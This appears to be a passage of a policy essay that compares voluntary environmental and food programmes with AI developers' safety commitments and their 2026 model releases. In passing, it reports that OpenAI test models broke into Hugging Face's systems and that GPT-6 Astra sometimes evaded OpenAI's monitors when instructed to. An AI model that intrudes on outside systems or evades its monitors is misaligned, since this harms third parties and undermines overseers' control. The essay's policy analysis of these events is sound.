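The association cited this reform when it answered its critics. It said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with "a modernized management system" and a security programme with outside verification. It added that the World Summit on Sustainable Development had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. Lenox replied that the industry had been getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

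The association had a point, because data ending in 1996 can't show how a programme redesigned in 2002 would perform. But later studies found little improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after certification became compulsory, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years, though serious accidents are so rare that a modest reduction would have been hard to detect.

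One likely reason is that the standard set no limit on emissions. To be certified, a company had to show auditors that it had a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in a draft of the emissions study. A dirty plant with good procedures could therefore pass. The White House accord on AI could have the same weakness, since it is vague about the controls themselves.

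Timing may also have mattered, because by the time auditing began, the law already required much of what Responsible Care involved. Laws and regulations covered only 13 per cent of the programme's activities in 1988, but 75 per cent by 2002.

Responsible Care may still have achieved something its members wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to others after the programme began. Investors and the public may have had good reason to be calmer, given the evidence on accidents. But King and Lenox warn that an association founded to protect a shared reputation can do so by improving only its image. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch don't have this option, because their income depends on the fish stock itself.

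### Results across other programmes

The chemical industry could be unusual. In *Reality Check* (2007), the economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected case studies of seven voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The table draws on *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, their summary for the American research institute Resources for the Future.

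| Programme | Incentive or pressure | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| 33/50, toxic chemicals, US | Publicity and expected regulation | Large in several studies, negative in one |
| Energy agreements, Denmark | Tax rebate, repayable if a firm broke its agreement | Reductions of 2 to 8 per cent |
| Climate change agreements, UK | Energy tax and emissions trading alongside | Modest |
| Keidanren plan, greenhouse gases, Japan | Threat of a tax or emissions trading | On target, but perhaps no better than business as usual |
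| Household energy saving, California | Expert advice | Savings of several per cent in at least two of three schemes |
| Cement industry, Germany | None at first | About the same progress as in the previous two decades |
| Climate Wise, energy use, US | Technical help | Little or none, and gone after two years |

The programmes' effects ranged from zero to 28 per cent. The effects of the energy programmes were all below 10 per cent, and typically close to 5 per cent. Bigger incentives attracted many more participants but made only a small difference to how much each participant did.

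The Californian schemes most resemble the Swedish advice, because they addressed households. Customers vaguely knew how to save energy but tended not to act until an expert suggested it. They then changed habits, such as running a second refrigerator, more often than they bought new equipment. This supports the idea that trusted advice can change behaviour when following it takes little effort or money.

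The highest figure, 28 per cent, comes from an early study of the 33/50 programme. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to reduce releases of 17 chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, measured from 1988. Releases fell by more than the targets. But *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of the field, describes two later findings that suggest the programme achieved less than it seemed to. Participants had made most of the reductions before the programme began, so some may have joined to get credit for past work. In the chemical industry, the apparent benefit disappeared when a researcher excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that firms had to phase out anyway under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

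Other researchers still think 33/50 worked. Innes and Sam found that it reduced pollution, mainly in 1991 and 1992, and that participants faced fewer inspections afterwards. The disagreement is partly about what firms would have done without the programme, which falling pollution totals can't show.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that the additional effects of voluntary programmes tend to be small. Their review also shows that membership can be a misleading sign of good performance. The EPA's flagship programme, Performance Track, rewarded environmental "leaders", but the agency's inspector general found that some members had more violations and toxic releases than their sector's average. The programme never had more than about 575 members out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Low participation is less of a problem for AI commitments, which most of the leading American developers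 have signed.

In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer defend such programmes where a law would be premature, lack political support or take a long time. They also expect larger gains in a new field, where firms haven't yet looked for cheap improvements, than in one like energy efficiency, where high bills have already made them look. This is a reason to hope for more than 5 per cent from AI developers, at least at first. But they also note that early gains may not last, because the most cooperative firms join first and everyone starts with the easiest changes.

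### British salt targets and the Responsibility Deal

Britain used two quite different voluntary approaches to food within a decade. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a public body, set out to reduce average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. After consulting the industry, it published targets in 2006 for 85 types of food. It tracked salt levels in products through a databank and measured people's salt intake from urine samples, so measuring progress towards the overall goal did not depend on companies' own reports.

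*Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* (Magnusson and Reeve, 2015) reports that average salt intake fell to about 8.1 grams by 2011. Between 2004 and 2011, the salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57 per cent and in sweet biscuits by 25 per cent. The programme missed its target by a wide margin, but a 15 per cent fall in a country's salt intake is impressive for a scheme without fines. *Multisectoral action to address noncommunicable diseases* (2024) calls it one of the most successful salt programmes anywhere.

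It is uncertain how much of the change the targets caused, because there was no comparable country without them. The agency also ran a public campaign, after which 43 per cent of adults said they were trying to eat less salt, up from 34 per cent. But *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (2012) found that the campaign led to only small reductions in the salt people used when preparing food. Manufacturers' new recipes therefore probably account for much of the change. Some companies might have changed their recipes without the agency, but it is less likely that so many would have done so across so many products at once.

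It is less clear how much companies feared a law. Legislation was always possible, and *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?* notes that many food companies reportedly expected it as early as the 1970s. But it also describes the government retreating from salt targets in the 1990s when the industry objected. The agency's measurements are better documented than any threat of legislation behind the programme.

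In 2010 a new government took nutrition policy away from the agency, and in 2011 it launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal. Companies and other organisations chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Industry held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the deal. Six health organisations withdrew from the alcohol part before the launch because they thought it put industry's interests first.

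*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) examined how many of the actions partners reported were likely to have resulted from the Deal.

| Area | Share of actions the Deal probably or possibly brought about |
|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

Most of the other pledged actions seemed to be under way already. One person from the business sector told the evaluators that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway". Partners also preferred pledges to inform customers over ones that might reduce sales, such as limits on marketing.

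These percentages are judgments, since there was no baseline from before the Deal and no comparison group. In *Getting England to be more physically active*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) assessed the physical activity pledges using partners' published plans and progress reports. A count of actions is also a poor measure of their importance, since one new recipe for a popular ready meal could do more for public health than fifty leaflets.

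Supporters of the Deal praised its transparency, because anyone could read what a company had pledged. Lansley also argued that businesses can reach people in ways that a government can't. Both points are fair, but publishing the pledges also helped evaluators see how little in them was new. Evaluators could check how much of the White House accord was new in the same way.

The Deal had a harder task than the agency, which makes their results difficult to compare. It inherited the agency's 2012 salt targets and in 2014 set stricter ones for 76 categories of food. By then companies had already made the easiest changes. A year later, several large companies, including Unilever, Kellogg's and McDonald's, had not signed up to the new targets. Magnusson and Reeve point out that companies faced no consequences for refusing to join or breaking a pledge. The percentages for the Deal cover much more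 than salt, so they don't measure whether its salt targets worked. Britain has kept the voluntary approach, and the current scheme has 108 targets (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*).

### Which design features went with additional effects

There is no strong evidence that any single feature makes voluntary programmes work, because programmes differ in many ways at once. A credible threat of law probably has the most support. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when mandatory rules are a realistic prospect. The EPA, for example, had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals in its 33/50 programme before launching it. But firms that expect a law may cut pollution to prepare for it, with or without a voluntary programme. Stronger outside pressure also made only a small difference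 in the energy programmes that Morgenstern and Pizer studied.

The evidence for penalties comes from a few cases. Danish firms that broke their energy agreements had to repay a tax rebate, and that programme was among the more effective ones. King and Lenox also discuss the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that one scholar credits with greatly reducing accident risk. It twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. However, the industry had few companies and limited competition, so penalties may not have been the main reason for the institute's success. Expulsion is almost untested, since Responsible Care threatened it but did not use it. American competition law often restricts how far rivals can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement, which could also hinder AI developers.

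**Measurable targets** help show whether a programme works, but the case that they cause success is weaker. The salt programme had them and made progress. German industry also had them, but it had met most of its 2005 targets by 2000, which suggests that they required little. In Chile, researchers attribute the success of agreements with several industries to a combination of clear targets, deadlines, monitoring and sanctions, so the effect of the targets alone is unknown.

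Researchers have tested **outside checks** more directly, with mixed results. Certification had no detectable benefit in Responsible Care. Results are somewhat more favourable for ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard also checked by outside auditors. In one of the most careful studies, certified facilities spent about a week less out of compliance with the law than other facilities, and there were some signs of lower toxic releases. Checks on results may work better than checks on procedures, but these studies don't compare the two.

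Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* and found that members performed better environmentally where a programme's internal rules were more rigorous. This is the broadest evidence that programme design matters, but it is weaker evidence that rigorous rules cause better performance, because strict programmes may put off firms that want only the reputation that membership brings.

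## Whether commitments have changed how AI models are released

AI developers have kept many of their safety commitments at least in part, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to the most dangerous abilities of their strongest models. But it is hard to identify a release that changed because of a commitment alone. In each of the 2026 cases, the developer also had a recent accident, a law or a worried government to consider, and both companies had by then loosened commitments that might have constrained them.

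### What companies disclose

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outside experts test its models. A company got a point for each indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met.

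The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, or four points. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

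These scores measure disclosed compliance. A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it didn't publish what it did, and only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything. Companies have good reasons to keep security details from potential thieves, and some signatories develop few models of their own, so the 17 per cent score probably makes security look worse than it was. Apple's score may also be low because it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

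A high score can also mislead. To treat companies equally, Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports. Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites one such report, a *Washington Post* story that OpenAI, the company with the top score, had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in a week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. An indicator that records only whether a company tests its models gives the same point for one week of tests as for three months.

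Vague wording helped companies meet the letter of their commitments. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report weaknesses, as promised, but Transformer found that their schemes excluded important problems, such as ways of tricking a model into helping with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, thought even a scheme with many such exclusions arguably satisfied the promise.

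None of these scores shows that the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such tests. If a company with 25 points had earned 20 of them before it signed, the commitments could have added at most five.

Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. This may be because they had more time to change, or because the companies that already took safety seriously signed first. The second explanation is the same selection problem that complicates studies of the chemical industry. The researchers recommend that companies report within about six months what they have done to meet each commitment, and in particular whether they acted differently because of it.

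### Safety reports that came late

In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, about three weeks before publishing its model card, a short document on the model's performance and risks. Google had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for significant new models. It called the March version experimental and said documentation would follow.

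A three-week delay is a small failure, and the promise set no deadline. But this was one of the easiest promises to keep, since writing up tests is much easier than postponing a launch. Google would very likely have published something anyway, because its researchers had introduced model cards years before the commitments. The promise could have led Google to publish the report by the launch, when users and critics most needed it, but it didn't.

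OpenAI did better with its main release of 2026. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model, and revised the card on three dates that month, once to correct test scores. But by then Californian law required large developers to publish a report on a new model no later than its release, so prompt publication in 2026 is weak evidence that developers now take the old promise more seriously.

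### Promises that developers rewrote

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge was part of a framework that set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability. According to Semafor, the framework's new version replaced a fixed trigger for stopping with more flexible responses. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

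Anthropic (2026) described the change more positively, saying that the new version keeps what had worked and makes its decisions more transparent and accountable. Many outsiders thought the company had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now consider developers' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to seriously interfere with its business.

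Both accounts are partly true. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, provides for regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and a published safety roadmap. It also contains recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Outsiders may well learn more about Anthropic's risks under this policy than under the old one, but the policy no longer sets a fixed line at which the company must stop.

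The rewrite is also evidence that the old pledge had some force. If Anthropic's leaders had expected to ignore the pledge or never to reach the threshold, they would have had little reason to accept bad publicity for dropping it. They probably thought it might one day force them to pause. They still dropped it once keeping it seemed to require a large sacrifice.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and it must keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. This limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a careless competitor, but two careful companies could still lower their standards a long way if each stayed only slightly stricter than a third.

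The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the list of dangers that OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company continued to restrict political uses of its models through other policies, but a model that became far more persuasive would no longer trigger any action under the framework.

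### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best test so far of whether a safety framework affects a release, because OpenAI had written in advance what it would do with such a model. OpenAI's framework has a level called "Critical" for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

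In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing, which did not include Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI discovered the breach a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's statements give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the breach | Paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks |
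| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted that training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

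Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what "halt" means. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company continued some training and tests of Astra that met its new security requirements, while many other tasks stayed paused. Continuing that work was reasonable if the new requirements amounted to the Critical standard, since under the framework OpenAI must halt only until it has specified that standard. But OpenAI had only begun to implement the requirements and was still planning to revise the framework. Someone who had read the framework in 2025 could fairly have expected a fuller stop.

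OpenAI gave Astra its formal Critical rating on the same day that it declared the safeguards sufficient. This timing helped its compliance record, because the company never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. However, OpenAI had told the public about the possible rating more than three weeks earlier and had tightened its rules without waiting to be certain.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. The safeguards also affect ordinary customers, because they can mistake legitimate work for misuse. If this happens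 to a business that uses Astra through its own software, the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI would be unlikely to accept all this just to look responsible, so its deployment practice did change. It is harder to tell whether the framework caused the change.

The two-week pause is poor evidence that the framework changed OpenAI's behaviour, because OpenAI began it after the breach and before it knew that Astra might be Critical. The measures of 7 August are better evidence. OpenAI announced them in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), based on a conclusion about Astra that it says it had reached only the night before. A framework with a defined threshold probably helps a company react this fast, since staff don't have to argue from scratch about what counts as dangerous.

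Even so, OpenAI would probably have taken many of the same steps without a framework. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, and its latest tests indicated that Astra was better at hacking than any earlier model. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe. A second breach that September would have damaged both efforts. The framework may therefore have added only a few weeks' delay and some stricter rules, or nothing at all.

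OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were "sufficient". Under the framework, an internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers instructed the model to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI argues that Astra is also less likely to break safety rules. That may be a good reason to release Astra, but the framework doesn't define how much remaining risk is acceptable, so outsiders can't use it to check OpenAI's judgment.

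*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for such assessments. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI broke up the team weeks before the company's most important assessment yet.

Some of the changes have outlasted the Astra release. OpenAI was still revising its framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), although it had expected to update it before reaching this level. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, presents isolated test environments, alignment tests before internal use and protections after release as the company's general practice. Precautions that began in an emergency may last because a company has already paid to set them up, much as some Swedish employers kept home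 working after the advice ended.

### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which let it restrict the model and still sell it widely. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

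This matches what a developer should do if it has promised to add safeguards before releasing a dangerous model, but it is also good business. Anthropic writes that it can offer Fable to all users because of the model's safeguards. Without them, it might have had to restrict the whole model to approved organisations and lose most of its customers. Adding the safeguards may therefore have cost Anthropic less than leaving them out, which would have given it a reason to add them even if it had promised nothing.

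The Government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw earlier versions of both models in June, which gave the company a strong reason to be careful. Anthropic later restored access. No voluntary commitment is known to have led to the withdrawal of a frontier model in this way.

OpenAI and Anthropic ended up with similar arrangements, offering everyone a model with safeguards and selected users fuller access, although their frameworks differed and Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. This suggests that pressures on both companies, such as government scrutiny and demand from security firms, mattered more than the exact wording of either framework. The evidence is weak, though, because the companies watch each other closely and one may have copied the other.

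The day after the Fable release, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the company meets it if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it based the announcement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

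The announcement had no visible effect on what Anthropic sold. Fable 5.2 was already out and was still available in December. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as noting that the release was Anthropic's first since an outside report on the acceleration, so the company knew about the issue when it launched. A policy with an automatic pause could have forced Anthropic to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop training once it reached such a threshold, but the 2026 policy allowed it to announce that it had crossed the threshold and continue.

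The disclosure still has some value, because investors, legislators and competitors now know that Anthropic expects much faster progress. But it is not purely a case of keeping a voluntary promise, since companies can face legal action for misleading investors in securities filings.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The US government asked developers to submit new models for review. It also reportedly asked some of them to pause a line of research, though the request may not have taken the form that newspapers described.

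In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and private messages secure. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the Trump administration made the request after at least three developers told it that their models were progressing faster than expected. It was unclear whether all of them paused. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the agency disputed the reports on 8 December.

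OpenAI and Anthropic had responded on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

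The companies' statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic's executive made the same argument about rivals when discussing unilateral commitments, but the rivals in this statement include foreign governments and criminals as well as other companies. The argument is reasonable, but according to VandeHei's article, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the American research, in which case continuing it might help an adversary.

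That same week the Government also publicly urged organisations to move quickly to newer forms of encryption that don't share these weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed this advice and brought forward their own move, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. So the companies openly followed advice that protected their own systems, but did not announce that they would comply with the reported request to stop a promising line of research. This resembles the pattern among Swedes and Danes, where people who were themselves at risk cut back most readily without a law. The comparison has limits, because the companies knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else and might have moved early without any advice. They may also have paused some research without saying so.

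Their decision to keep the methods secret is just as hard to interpret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two earlier findings openly. By December the company was withholding details. The Government's involvement may have caused this change, and the companies say they consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. But the July findings did not affect any system in use, whereas the later ones concerned cryptography that protects the internet, so a careful company might have withheld the details without being asked.

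This request also carried more threat than the Swedish advice. The same administration had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's little-known role to "a secret regulatory regime". A developer that receives a polite request from such a government has to consider what might happen to its next release if it refuses. Because the request was private, outsiders can't compare what the government asked for with what the companies did.

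### Who can check

In 2024 outsiders mostly had to rely on what developers chose to publish. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights advocacy group, told Transformer that even when companies said they had tested their models thoroughly, nobody outside knew exactly what they had tested for or what they had found. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

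By late 2026 some outsiders had much more access to AI companies. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The pilot includes a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, a procedure for disputes and rules on conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

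METR has already used its access to contradict a developer. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. METR's work may have prompted the announcement, although Anthropic could have been preparing it for weeks.

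The same case shows that a developer can still limit what the public learns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic thought publishing it could help other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's summary, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

Assessors with access to a model can report that the developer ignored its own safety framework, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. Outside auditors in the American chemical industry checked procedures that set no limits, and they made no detectable difference to emissions. AI assessors could do better because they can examine the models as well as the paperwork. That will depend partly on whether developers' promises stay precise enough for an assessor to say that a company has broken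 one.

### Several causes at once

In March 2020 the virus and the advice reached Stockholm at almost the same time, so researchers couldn't use phone records to separate their effects. AI developers face at least as many influences at once. A company may delay a model to keep a promise, obey a law, avoid a lawsuit, reassure investors or stay on good terms with the Government, and the same delay can serve all of these purposes.

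This makes the additional effect of a promise hard to measure and even hard to define. Suppose that delaying a release would cost a developer $40 million, and that the promise, the law and the fear of lawsuits each give it reasons to wait worth $25 million. Together these are worth $75 million, so the developer waits. Without the promise they would be worth $50 million, and it would still wait. The promise therefore has no additional effect, and by the same reasoning neither does the law or the fear of lawsuits. But with only one of the three, the developer would release the model. A study could correctly report that removing any single pressure would change nothing, but a government would be wrong to conclude that it could safely remove two.

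Companies' own documents only partly show which practices are voluntary and which the law requires. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework that explains how its practices meet Californian and European rules, and described its original framework as including practices that go further than the law requires. Those extra practices look voluntary, but California has made published frameworks binding, so a practice can begin as a promise and become a legal duty. Having two documents may also let OpenAI argue that the state can enforce only one of them.

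Decisions made before 2026 are better evidence of the effect of voluntary commitments, because California's law was not yet in force. Two of them, Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's revision of its framework to allow for careless rivals, are not encouraging. But they are not a fair sample, because a missing safety report makes the news, while a team that spends another week on tests to keep a company promise usually doesn't.

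The methods that worked for Sweden are not much use here. Comparing developers just above and just below the computing-power and revenue cut-offs in California's law, as researchers compared Swedes on either side of age 70, would require many developers near those cut-offs. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

Records of individual decisions are more promising. For example, if OpenAI's internal plans had scheduled Astra for mid-August, and managers had cited the framework when they moved the date on the night they concluded that the model might be Critical, that would be fairly direct evidence of an additional effect. If the plans already gave 3 September as the release date, the framework probably didn't delay the release. Embedded assessors who can read such plans and talk to the staff who made them could find out which happened, and could publish the answer if the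 company allowed it.
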